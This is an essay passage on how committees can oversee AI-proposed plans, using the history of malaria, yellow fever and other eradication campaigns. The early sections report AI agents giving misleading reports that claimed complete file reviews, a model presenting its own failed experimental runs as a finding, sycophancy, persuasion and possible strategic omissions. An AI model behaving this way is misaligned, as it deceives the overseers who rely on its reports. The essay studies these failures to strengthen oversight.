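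Reviewing the finished work didn't improve the models' estimates in the programming study. Estimates made before any code existed were, if anything, slightly better at separating successes from failures, though the difference could be chance. One model put its chance of success on a task at 45% because the solution depended on a name it couldn't look up. After it read a tidy-looking solution, its estimate was 82%, and the solution failed. A long, coherent plan could reassure an AI reviewer in the same way, and probably a human one too.

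A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Researchers with access to a model's internals may eventually get a better estimate than the one in its answer. Until then, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends using agents' confidence scores to rank options, and not reading them as probabilities without first correcting them against results. If a system gives one plan 95% and another 70%, the first may be more likely to succeed even if both percentages are wrong.

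Research resembles planning more than programming does. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI systems on tasks from their own organisation by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements, and models did worse where a task called for judgment. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer Fable averaged 82%, but that none of six models met the full standard on any task. In research tasks the models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The score rose 17 points in a month, so any fixed view of what these systems can't do will soon be wrong. Their preference for their own work is more worrying here, because a committee might well ask the system that proposed a plan to compare it with a rival.

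*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) comes closest to testing plans themselves. Experts rated research ideas from an AI system and from human researchers, other researchers carried the ideas out, and reviewers scored the results. The AI ideas' rating for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13 out of ten, while the human ideas' rating fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that the final difference between the AI and human ideas isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the AI ideas may have been no worse in the end. But the experts had overrated the AI ideas by almost two points on paper. This overconfidence was the experts', since the AI system had only supplied the ideas.

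### Persuasion and flattery

People can also change their minds because an AI system argues well. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a person or GPT-4, and asked for their opinions before and after. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more afterwards were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, there was no clear difference.

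*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting models to put more information into their replies, and where they increased persuasiveness they also tended to reduce accuracy. The experiments used brief conversations about politics with members of the public. A technical committee with months to deliberate may be harder to sway, but it will also be reading a plan that is much longer and contains more facts.

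Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how eleven models and humans replied to people describing their own behaviour. The models approved of the behaviour about 50% more often than the humans did. In two further experiments with 1,604 participants, people who talked to a flattering model about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better.

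A health minister who asks an AI system for a plan to eradicate malaria has already shown it which answer they want. The committee reviewing the plan can easily test whether this affects the system's confidence. It gives the same plan to several fresh sessions of the model, tells some that the reader hopes to approve it and others that the reader expects to refuse it, and asks each for the probability that the plan will succeed. If the answers drop from 95% for the hopeful reader to 60% for the doubtful one, the system's confidence depends on the reader as well as the plan.

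An AI system may also be more confident in a plan that it appears to have written itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models the same answers to test questions, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident on average when the answer seemed to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. These were fairly small models with openly available weights, and the largest often showed only a weak effect. Still, it is easy to present the plan as someone else's when asking a system how confident it is.

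### Comparing the AI system with the planners of 1955

An AI system would have had advantages over WHO's malaria planners. A system that had read everything on malaria would have come across the critics' objections many times. It also would not have spent its early career on mosquito control, as many of the leaders had. And it could have revised plans quickly, because it could do in days the large amount of expert work needed to fit dozens of national plans to local conditions.

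Reading widely is an advantage for an AI system, but it can also expose the system to false reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that AI research agents sometimes adopted the conclusions of credible-looking documents that the team had made up. Safeguards reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. India's inflated vaccination records from the early 1960s could have misled an AI planner in the same way.

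An AI system may overstate its confidence in a plan even though it has no career to advance. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that the scoring systems used in training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Such training could leave a model with much the same habit of sounding certain as an ambitious official. The company that sells the model also has a stake in its success.

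Copies of one model are likely to share its errors. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If they err independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistake, all three miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement provides no more evidence than a single review. Real copies fall between these cases because their answers vary from run to run. A dozen governments could consult the same model about the same plan and mistake its repeated answer for independent agreement.

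Models from different companies share errors too. The three in the programming study agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs, they agreed in just 44% of cases but were right in 38% of those. Discussion among AI agents isn't a dependable cure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that it raised the agents' confidence by about 10 points when the group was wrong and by about 6 when it was right, and that wrong groups ended up nearly 90% confident. (AI critics with a different task from the proposer's may do better, and an overseer reviewing a plan step by step can use them.)

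The planners of 1955 were also easier to investigate than an AI model is. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier studies, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. People give misleading accounts of their reasons too, but they leave other evidence. Historians can, for example, compare Candau's public defence of smallpox eradication with the doubts he shared with his regional directors.

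Finally, an AI system might have aims other than the ones it states. Training shapes a model's aims only indirectly, and developers have no fully reliable way to check the result. None of the studies here shows a system altering a public health plan to serve its own aims, and a system can be overconfident without having hidden aims. WHO's planners had private aims too, but their colleagues could guess at them because they were familiar ones, such as getting money for the department or having a success before retirement.

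### Mistakes and omissions

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues could find the error because all the information they needed was available, and nothing suggests an attempt to hide anything.

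The committee can use the proposer's help when checking for honest mistakes. It can have someone redo the calculations, or ask a fresh session of the same model to look for faults. In the programming study, asking Claude to find bugs cut its average calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24. Asking GPT to do so lowered its estimates equally for good and bad work, and a simple statistical correction did better. The committee should also ask what result would show that the approach itself is wrong. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that kept predicting improvement while its program averaged a score of about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method. Agents tended to attribute poor results to the settings or training time and rarely questioned the approach. The malaria planners made a similar mistake when they assumed that only administrative problems remained.

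A strategic omission is something the proposer leaves out of a plan because including it would make approval less likely. Checking each line won't reveal the omission if every line is true, and a proposer asked for more detail can leave the same thing out again. The committee therefore needs information that the proposer doesn't control.

Zhdanov's 1958 report included the Leicester system, but the Soviet draft resolution left it out, possibly without any harmful intent. A delegate could have studied the resolution for a week without noticing the omission, but would have seen it within minutes by comparing the two documents.

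For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI agents sets of files with planted defects to review, then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The study doesn't establish a motive, and the agents may simply have lost track of what they had read. The motive hardly matters to the committee at this stage, because the report looks complete either way.

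A committee can check a plan for omissions by writing down, before reading it, what any such plan has to cover, including the best-known objections and the cheapest alternative. It can also keep a record of what the system read and compare it with what the plan cites. Another test is to add a relevant but awkward document to the system's material, such as a report of insecticide resistance in one district, and check whether the plan mentions it. If it doesn't, the committee should find out why before trusting the rest of the plan. A mistake should be corrected, but a deliberate omission would be a reason to stop using that system to propose plans.

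### When the AI system may deserve more trust than the committee

It would be unfair to hold an AI system to a standard that the committee doesn't meet. The ten best bots do as well as professional forecasters, and the average committee member isn't a professional forecaster. People are also overconfident on hard questions, and the World Health Assembly of 1955 preferred the worse of two projects with almost no dissent. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and one human volunteer. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, and the better calibrated of the two models was, if anything, underconfident. One volunteer with a minute per question is weak evidence about people in general, and five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence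 accordingly. But the best systems can clearly judge how likely their answers are to be right, at least on short questions.

If the committee overrules a better forecaster whenever it feels uneasy, it will make worse decisions. For the parts of a plan that resemble ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a factory will deliver its vaccine by June, the committee should probably rely on a good AI forecast rather than its own opinion. That forecast should come from a system that didn't write the plan.

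How much weight the committee should give to an AI system's confidence in its whole plan depends on how often the system is confident about plans that fail. In the programming study, models reviewing finished work in the ordinary way gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the work that failed. Suppose a planning system did the same, and was also confident about every plan that would succeed. At the 25% base rate for eradication campaigns, 25 of every 100 plans would succeed, and the system would be confident about all of them, as well as 54 of the 75 that would fail. Of the 79 plans it was confident about, 25 would succeed, so its confidence would raise the committee's estimate of the chance of success from 25% to 32%.

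A system told to look for faults first was confident about 45% of the work that failed, so its confidence would raise a plan's chance of success to 43%. If a system were confident about only 10% of its failures, its confidence would raise that chance to 77%, and a committee that ignored it would be making a serious mistake. Programming tasks are an imperfect guide to eradication campaigns, and these models are already about a year old. A developer who wants an overseer to take 95% confidence seriously should therefore report how often the current system has been this confident about long, difficult work that then failed.

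## Hidden assumptions

A hidden assumption is an unstated, untested condition that must hold for a plan to work. Reviewers can check every line of the plan and still miss it, because it is not written there.

A hidden assumption differs from a known risk, which planners have named and can prepare for. The malaria planners knew that mosquitoes might become resistant to DDT, so they hurried. A hidden assumption also differs from an error of fact. If a plan lists 40,000 houses in a district that has 60,000, someone can count the houses and correct the figure.

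Planners can know a fact well and still miss an assumption that depends on it. Everyone who ran the malaria programme knew that DDT killed mosquitoes as they rested on walls. So the programme could work only if nearly all malaria-carrying mosquitoes rested there, in every country that joined. A mathematical model from the same years shows how much the programme depended on this behaviour.

### Macdonald's malaria model

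In the early 1950s George Macdonald, a British malariologist, worked out why DDT was so effective. He later helped turn the idea into policy as rapporteur for the expert committee report that set out the phases of the malaria programme (Smith, Battle et al., 2012, *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*).

Macdonald saw that only old mosquitoes transmit malaria. When a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite has to develop for 10 to 16 days before the mosquito can pass it on, and most mosquitoes die before then. An insecticide that shortens their lives therefore has a much larger effect on malaria than on the number of mosquitoes.

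Vectorial capacity expresses this as a number. It counts the potentially infectious bites that will eventually come from all the mosquitoes that bite one infected person on one day. Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016), in *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, give the classical formula:

*m* · *a*² · *p*ⁿ / (−ln *p*)

Here *m* is the number of mosquitoes per person, *a* is the number of times a mosquito bites a person each day, *p* is the probability that a mosquito survives one day, *n* is the number of days the parasite needs to develop, and ln is the natural logarithm.

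An infected person gets *m* × *a* bites a day. A share *p*ⁿ of the mosquitoes that bite live long enough to become infectious. Those mosquitoes live another 1/(−ln *p*) days on average and bite *a* times a day. The formula multiplies these quantities. The biting rate *a* appears twice because a mosquito has to bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on.

*Measuring Malaria for Elimination* (Smith, Smith and Hay, 2009) calculates R0, the number of new cases per case, by multiplying vectorial capacity by the number of days a person stays infectious and by the chance that a bite transmits the parasite in each direction. Of these, spraying changes only vectorial capacity, so R0 falls in the same proportion.

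Suppose the parasite needs ten days to mature inside a mosquito, and 90% of mosquitoes survive each day. About 35% of them live long enough to become infectious, and those live another 9.5 days on average. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, fewer than 3% live long enough, and those live another 2.8 days on average. Having fewer infectious mosquitoes reduces transmission about 12-fold, and their shorter remaining lives reduce it about 3.4-fold, for a total of about 42-fold. If each case used to lead to 20 more, it now leads to about 0.5, and malaria dies out.

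Now suppose that 10% of the mosquitoes never touch a sprayed wall, perhaps because they bite people outdoors and rest in the bushes. These mosquitoes still cause two new cases, a tenth of the original 20, and the other 90% cause about 0.4. Each case then leads to about 2.4 more, and the campaign fails, although the mathematics is correct in both examples.

A deadlier insecticide would not rescue this campaign. Even if it killed every mosquito that touched it, the tenth that never touch it would still produce two new cases from each old one. Improving the model wouldn't help much either. Brady and colleagues point out that Macdonald underestimated the benefit of killing adult mosquitoes, partly because shorter lives also mean fewer mosquitoes at any one time. Correcting this raises the 42-fold reduction to about 140-fold, but with the untouched mosquitoes included, the campaign still ends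 at 2.1 new cases per old one, instead of 2.4. An expert could spend years on refinements like this without learning that the campaign was going to fail.

Mosquitoes that escape control measures are common. After people in southern Kenya began to use treated bed nets, one species of malaria mosquito declined sharply while a closely related species was hardly affected. Brady and colleagues think similar mixtures of species may occur in most places now trying to eliminate malaria.

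An older method, draining or treating the water where larvae live, could have reduced all the mosquitoes, including those that avoid walls. In this example, removing 60% of all mosquitoes would bring 2.4 down to just under 1. But the malaria programme had abandoned such measures. According to Nájera and colleagues, its supporters saw them as unnecessary and even as opposed to eradication.

The model also treats everybody as equally likely to get bitten. Smith, Smith and Hay cite a proposal that 20% of people receive 80% of the bites. Those people catch malaria more often and also infect more mosquitoes, so each person's contribution to transmission rises with the square of the number of bites they get. With that split, R0 is 3.25 times as high as the average biting rate suggests. If a planner had calculated an R0 of 20, the true value would be 65, and a 42-fold reduction would leave it at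 about 1.6.

### What the malaria plan took for granted

*Malaria eradication in Mexico* (Malagón, 2008) lists six assumptions behind the campaign, many of which turned out to be wholly or partly wrong. They include that mosquitoes bite indoors at night, that they then rest on the walls, and that spraying the walls is enough to stop transmission. Nájera and colleagues add broader assumptions, such as that no further research was necessary. The table combines the two accounts.

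| What the plan needed | Doubted by 1955? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes bite indoors at night and rest on walls | In part: an adviser in Mexico wanted studies of local mosquitoes | Mosquitoes in southern Mexico avoided the insecticide |
| Planners already know enough | Yes, about tropical Africa | WHO had to return to research in the 1960s |
| Early successes are typical of everywhere | Yes, critics pointed to areas with poor communications and no health service | Most gains came where control already worked well |
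| Spraying is enough without drugs or drainage | Not among the main objections | Transmission continued in "problem areas" |
| Infections die out within three to five years | Not among the main objections | Slower where people carried several infections |
| Epidemics will not return after transmission stops | Only the danger of lost immunity | Ceylon had a major epidemic in 1968–69 |

The critics of 1955 did best on the broad assumptions. Even without knowing where mosquitoes sit, they could see that a method tested in a few places might not suit the rest of the world. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* recounts that planners based the campaign's logistics largely on results in Greece.

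Wilbur Downs, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's malaria work in Mexico until 1952, criticized the narrower assumption about walls. He complained that the government sprayed DDT without first finding out which mosquitoes carried the disease. Fred Soper, who had led the Brazilian mosquito campaign, thought long, detailed studies would be needed only if DDT failed. There was a case for this, since research takes time and DDT might not have stayed effective for long. But it meant that Mexico would discover the problem by spraying the whole country. By 1960 malaria had almost gone from the Gulf coast, while people in many areas along the Pacific coast were still catching it.

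Two items on Malagón's list contradict each other. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium malariae* can live in a person for 10 to 40 years, yet the campaign expected malaria to disappear after three years without transmission, later extended to five. That species caused only about 1% of infections in Mexico, so the contradiction may have made little difference there, but a reviewer could have found it without fieldwork.

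The three-year timetable also depended on people carrying only one infection at a time. An untreated infection lasts about 200 days on average, so once transmission stops, the share of people with parasites should fall by about 80% a year and reach 1% of its starting level within three years. At Pare-Taveta, a pilot area on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, the share fell more slowly and was still falling when officials stopped spraying after three and a half years. The 80% figure was right for people with one infection, but where malaria is intense, people carry several at once and take longer to clear them.

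Macdonald's first mathematical paper on malaria had dealt with multiple infections, so the necessary knowledge was readily available. Pare-Taveta also shows that a hidden assumption can make officials abandon a measure that is working.

### Yellow fever in forest monkeys

The yellow fever campaign assumed that the disease lived only in people and in one mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, which breeds around houses. If so, an outbreak would end once most people in a town had caught the disease and become immune. Only large cities would have enough newcomers to keep the virus going, so clearing the mosquito from those cities would end yellow fever everywhere.

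There was good evidence for assuming that yellow fever had no animal host. William Gorgas, an American army doctor, got rid of the disease in Havana and Panama, and it then declined across the surrounding region. The Rockefeller Foundation took up eradication in 1915 and asked him to lead the work. Mitman (2025) recounts in *A Virus in the Forest* that in 1920, members of the foundation's commission to West Africa thought these successes made it unnecessary to consider an animal host. By 1925, experts believed the end of yellow fever in the Americas was near.

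Soper (1937), in *The Newer Epidemiology of Yellow Fever*, describes how the theory failed. From 1930, his staff routinely examined liver tissue from people who had died after a short illness. In the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, they found that seven years of work in the main cities had removed yellow fever only from those cities. People were dying of it even in the dry interior, which the planners had classed as "non-infectible". Families there stored water at home because of the droughts, and the mosquito bred in the containers. Once teams treated every rural house, the disease disappeared.

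More of the same work was enough in Pernambuco but not elsewhere. In 1932 researchers confirmed an outbreak in a Brazilian valley that had no *Aedes aegypti*. A new mouse-based blood test for past infection then showed that the yellow fever virus had been present in much of the Amazon valley during 20 years when nobody had reported it. Wild monkeys had antibodies too. Later work in Colombia found the virus in mosquitoes that live high in the forest canopy and bite workers when a felled tree brings them to the ground. Campaigns in the cities could not remove the virus from the forest.

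Doctors had described this form of the disease long before. In 1887 doctors in Bolivia reported yellow fever far from any known source and predicted that many authorities would not believe them. In 1907 doctors at the emerald mines of Muzo, in Colombia, concluded that workers caught yellow fever in the forest, during the day and away from the houses. Gorgas visited Muzo in 1916 and decided that the cases could not be yellow fever, because he thought the conditions for it did not exist there.

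Henry Carter, who had worked with Gorgas, turned this reasoning into a rule. If someone reported yellow fever where the necessary conditions were missing, he wrote, "we know that the disease reported as such is not yellow fever". A planner who follows that rule will never find an exception to the theory, even if many exist.

Proving that there was an animal host would have been difficult before about 1930, because experts did not fully trust the liver examination until 1928 or 1929, and the mouse test came in 1931. But there were reasons to suspect one by 1907, and Gorgas visited the mines in 1916. If he had taken the Muzo report seriously, the foundation would probably still have cleared the cities, which saved lives in any case. But it might not have promised eradication, and it could have planned for permanent mosquito control from the start.

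An AI system would be much more likely than Gorgas to find an obscure Spanish report from 1887. The system might not believe the report, though, because nearly every expert source from the next 40 years contradicted it.

### Guinea worm in dogs

The Guinea worm campaign also assumed that its parasite had no important animal host. In 2012, Chad became the first country to discover recent infections in dogs, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). Ethiopia found the worm in baboons a year later, and South Sudan has since found it in small wild carnivores such as genets. In 2023 WHO changed its definition of eradication to require three years without adult female worms in animals as well as people.

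It is harder to say whether anyone could have discovered the infections in dogs earlier. A worm hanging from a dog's leg is easy to see, and asking villagers about their dogs while asking about their children would have taken almost no extra effort. The word "recent" also implies that people had seen older infections in dogs. But there were millions of human cases when the campaign began, so a few hundred infected dogs would have seemed unimportant. Dogs may also have contributed very little to transmission at that time. People searching early could have found a few infected dogs and reasonably concluded that they didn't matter.

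The two campaigns differ more in what happened after they discovered infected animals. The yellow fever campaign could not vaccinate or confine the monkeys, so it had to give up eradication. In the Guinea worm campaign, Chad cut its known dog infections by 94%, from 1,935 in 2019 to 118 in 2025, by tethering dogs, treating ponds and burying fish waste. It may not be possible to do the same for baboons and genets. So far, however, the failed assumption has made the Guinea worm campaign longer and more expensive but has not made success impossible.

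### Whether AI systems notice missing premises

Researchers test language models on hidden assumptions by asking questions that contain a false premise, such as why an event happened when it never did. A good answer corrects the premise. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models handle obvious cases easily, so the harder test is a false premise that appears only after several steps of reasoning.

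Results vary a lot between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions to a small model that runs on users' own devices, and it made up an answer to 69% of them. Comparable Gemma, Llama and Ministral models made up answers to 7% to 26%. The small model refused fewer than 1% of the ordinary questions, so it was not generally cautious or confused.

Questions from real people seem harder. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on questions from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions had a false premise, and the models answered these as fluently as the sound ones. The paper measured how often each model was more doubtful about a false-premise question than about a sound one, where guessing would score 50%. Based on their confidence, the models scored between 49% and 58%. When told to check the premise,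 four models reached 64% to 67%, while the fifth approved nearly every question and did worse than guessing.

Asking a model "Is there anything wrong with the premise?" helps a little in finding hidden assumptions, but given these scores, a reassuring answer is weak evidence that there are none. The wording of a request can matter too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question took them more strongly for granted. A minister who asks for "a plan to eradicate yellow fever by clearing mosquitoes from the cities" assumes that clearing the cities would be enough to eradicate the disease.

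The models named in the forum study are small and far behind the best current systems, so today's models may do better. Training can also help. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that models that handle both images and text still struggled with false premises, but improved significantly after training on a large set of them.

A planning system has the different task of noticing the premises in its own work. The programming and file-review studies described earlier are discouraging, because the final estimate or report could leave out something the work depended on, such as a name the model couldn't look up or a file it hadn't read. An overseer should therefore ask for a list of assumptions before the system writes the plan, then compare that list with the final plan.

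*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a program that builds test questions by deleting one sentence containing a number from a problem and asking a model whether the problem can still be solved. If it can't, the sentence was essential. An overseer can similarly reverse an assumption to check whether the system's confidence depends on it. The overseer gives a fresh session of the system the same request, but adds that local mosquitoes bite outdoors. If the system proposes the same spraying campaign with the same 95% confidence, its confidence didn't depend on where mosquitoes bite, although the campaign's success does.

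### Finding the assumptions that matter

Every plan rests on an endless number of assumptions. The planners of a spraying campaign assume that the trucks will start, that the country will still exist next year and that DDT will remain poisonous. If overseers had to test every assumption, they could never approve a plan, and a committee that wanted to block one could always find another assumption to question.

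Overseers need to know only the assumptions whose failure would reverse their decision. A campaign that kills mosquitoes by spraying walls is not worth starting if a tenth of the mosquitoes avoid the walls, so overseers need to know that the plan assumes mosquitoes will land there. They can ignore the assumption that the trucks will keep running, because somebody can repair a broken truck and the campaign can go on.

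A planner can tell these apart with sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how far it can move before the result changes. The last column of the table shows the value of each input at which the spraying campaign would start to fail.

| Input | Value in the plan | Campaign fails at about |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mosquitoes that touch a sprayed wall | 100% | 97% or less |
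| Daily survival of those mosquitoes | 70% | 75% or more |
| New cases per case before spraying | 20 | 42 or more |
| Days the parasite needs to develop | 10 | 7 or fewer |

The committee can ignore the last row, because the parasite needs at least ten days and so no realistic value would change the decision. The number of new cases per case before spraying depends on the place. The highest estimates from 121 African populations exceed 1,000, and spraying would leave such a place with 24 new cases for every old one. The first row deserves the most attention, because a very small change would make the campaign fail and hardly anyone had measured the true value. Researchers could have measured it by catching mosquitoes for some nights in each region, which would have cost little compared with spraying every house for years.

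An AI system can do these calculations for hundreds of inputs in minutes. It should report the value at which the decision changes, as the table does, as well as the results for the range it considers plausible. A planner who believes that 99% to 100% of mosquitoes rest on walls will test that range and find no problem. The 97% figure doesn't depend on the planner's belief, and the committee can show it to someone who studies mosquitoes.

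Changing one input at a time can miss failures that occur only when two inputs change together. If 2% of the mosquitoes avoid the walls, each case leads to about 0.9 new cases and the campaign still works. It also works if the mosquitoes' daily survival is 73% instead of 70%. If both happen, each case leads to 1.2 new cases and the campaign fails. Once the committee has a short list of sensitive inputs, it should have the system vary them together.

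The more serious weakness is that nobody can vary an input that was left out of the calculation. Macdonald's formula has no symbol for an animal host, and the yellow fever planners could have tested every number they had without thinking of monkeys. The reply to the objection is therefore incomplete, because it only helps overseers choose which of the assumptions they already know about are worth testing.

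To find a missing input, the committee supposes that the campaign has done everything in the plan and the infection has still returned, then asks where it came from. There are few possible answers: it could have survived in people nobody found, in animals, in the environment or in a laboratory. The committee adds each of these to the analysis as an extra source of infection, which the original plan had in effect set at zero. Even a very low value for animals reverses the decision. If monkeys can keep the virus going among themselves, no amount of work on human cases will eradicate it.

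The committee should also ask for reports that experts have dismissed because the accepted theory ruled them out. Most will be mistaken, but a few days of searching would have turned up Muzo. People outside the profession may also have noticed the exception. During an outbreak on the Mato Grosso plateau in Brazil in 1934, settlers believed they caught the new disease in the fields beside the uncut forest. Soper's colleagues investigated and found that the settlers were right.

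## Local knowledge

Local knowledge is what people in a place know from practice and a central planner does not. The settlers on the Mato Grosso plateau, for example, noticed that they caught yellow fever beside the forest.

The best-known argument for its importance comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority could plan a whole economy. He accepted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship has room to spare this week. Hayek argued that this kind of knowledge can't reach the centre as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter. A count of sprayed houses, for instance, includes the house whose owner replastered the walls a week later. (Hayek never used the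 phrase "local knowledge", according to Econlib's *Russ and Pete’s Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, but his followers do.)

Hayek thought that people on the spot need to know what is happening elsewhere, besides their local knowledge, to make good decisions. In a market, people get this information from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without knowing why. An eradication campaign has no such price, and a villager who knows of a smallpox case may gain nothing by reporting it. The smallpox campaign in effect created a price by offering rewards for reports. In India, the reward reached 1,000 rupees in 1975.

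### Facts and skills

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that several grand state projects, including Soviet collective farms and Tanzania's planned villages, failed partly because officials ignored practical skill. He called this skill *metis*, a Greek word for the cunning that comes from long experience.

One of Scott's examples is about pest control. Red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree in the Malaysian village where he was living. An elderly neighbour knew that small black ants were their enemies. He laid out dried palm fronds in which the black ants would lay eggs, waited several weeks until the eggs began to hatch, and leaned the fronds against the tree. The black ants then drove off the red ones.

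The neighbour knew that black ants attack red ants, a fact that anyone could have recorded in one sentence, though nobody had. The rest of what the neighbour knew was skill, such as knowing where to put the fronds and when the eggs were ready.

A planner can collect unrecorded facts by asking for them. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper about knowledge in workplaces, says that some people hide what they know, but that most know-how goes unshared for other reasons, such as lack of time to explain it. Skills are harder to collect because people often can't explain how they do something. A herder may spot a sick cow at once but struggle to explain how he did it. The planner then has to hire the herder or leave the decision to him. A questionnaire would miss most of what he knows, and the planner might believe that it had captured everything.

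### Malaria without the malariologists

Before DDT, malariologists were field scientists who helped governments decide what to do about malaria in a particular place. Nájera and colleagues describe how the eradication programme turned their job into management and then gave it to other people. The planners thought the old experts' experience was unnecessary and even harmful, particularly if they kept changing the strategy to suit local conditions. WHO set up training centres for new staff, preferably young ones. Managers were supposed to prevent local departures from the central plan. Countries stopped draining marshes and protecting people from bites.

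Fixed numbers also replaced judgment. WHO's expert committee had advised searching harder for patients once cases fell to "manageable proportions". An experienced malariologist could work with that phrase, but campaign managers found it too vague and asked for a more precise one. The committee then said that a country testing enough blood could stop routine spraying when it had fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, and later lowered the figure to 0.1. It insisted that local experience should still guide the decision, but managers soon treated the figures as thresholds. A district of 100,000 people with 40 known cases a year would have met the 0.5 threshold, whether the cases were scattered or all in one valley where malaria was spreading.

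This approach had advantages. The programme had to work in 63 countries and had too few experienced malariologists to run it. New staff can learn a numerical rule in an afternoon, and the rule stops an ambitious manager from declaring success too early. The old experts could not have eradicated malaria from tropical Africa either, because nobody knew how.

But they would probably have noticed problems sooner. The programme did not confirm until the mid-1960s that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide, and Ceylon's surveillance staff did not consider a well-known epidemic cycle. By the 1970s the routine work had also driven many professionals away, which made it harder for countries to change their strategy when eradication failed.

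### China's malaria programme

The People's Republic of China took its seat in WHO only in the 1970s, so before then it could go against WHO's guidance and rely on local health workers without losing any WHO money. In the 1980s China tested insecticide-treated bed nets, and by 1988 it had distributed more than 2.4 million, well before WHO recommended them.

China also got a drug from old medical practice. In 1967 the government began a secret search for new malaria treatments. Tu Youyou, a chemist, read a fourth-century recipe for soaking sweet wormwood in water and drinking the juice. The recipe didn't involve boiling, so she suspected that heat destroyed the active ingredient, and she extracted it at a lower temperature. The result was artemisinin, the basis of today's standard malaria treatment. Laboratory tests were needed to distinguish sweet wormwood from the thousands of traditional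 remedies that didn't work against malaria.

WHO certified China as free of malaria in 2021. The country once had about 30 million cases a year, so this was a major success, but it is mixed evidence for local control. China still had about 24 million cases in 1970, and the government responded with large campaigns across several provinces. In the final years, it imposed a national rule requiring staff to report each case within one day, investigate it within three and respond within seven. China also became much richer over the same period.

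### Differences between smallpox programmes

WHO let each country choose its own methods in the smallpox campaign. Foege, who had stopped the 1966 outbreak in Nigeria, called the result "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth".

Suppose each of 20 programmes has a 10% chance of finding a much better method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88% if they all try different things, but only 10% if they all follow the same plan. The other programmes benefit only if they hear about the discovery, so somebody at the centre has to compare results and pass them on.

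WHO was often bad at passing on news. When an emergency request for vaccine came from Uganda, the regional office took five months to pass it on to Geneva. By then Henderson's team had heard about the outbreak from informal contacts and dealt with it. Henderson wanted WHO's advisers to work in the field and encouraged those who preferred to advise from a distance to leave.

Foege helped run the campaign, and Bhattacharya and Campani cite his memoir as an example of a participant's selective memory. But they agree with him that the campaign varied, and they think the official history leaves out much of the experimentation in the field. This doesn't prove that variety caused the success, since there was no uniform smallpox campaign to compare it with. WHO headquarters also had to push some countries to adopt surveillance-containment after others had shown that it worked. If it had respected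 every national preference, mass vaccination would have gone on longer.

### Rinderpest and the herders

Rinderpest could kill most of the cattle in a herd that had never been exposed to the virus. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa, and famine followed. By the early 1960s Walter Plowright, a British vet working in Kenya, had developed a vaccine that protected an animal for life with one dose.

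Between 1962 and 1976, African governments and foreign donors ran a mass campaign called Joint Project 15 to vaccinate cattle against rinderpest in 22 countries. Reported outbreaks fell to very few, and governments cut back on vaccination and surveillance. But the virus had survived in a few remote areas, and in the early 1980s it spread across much of the continent again.

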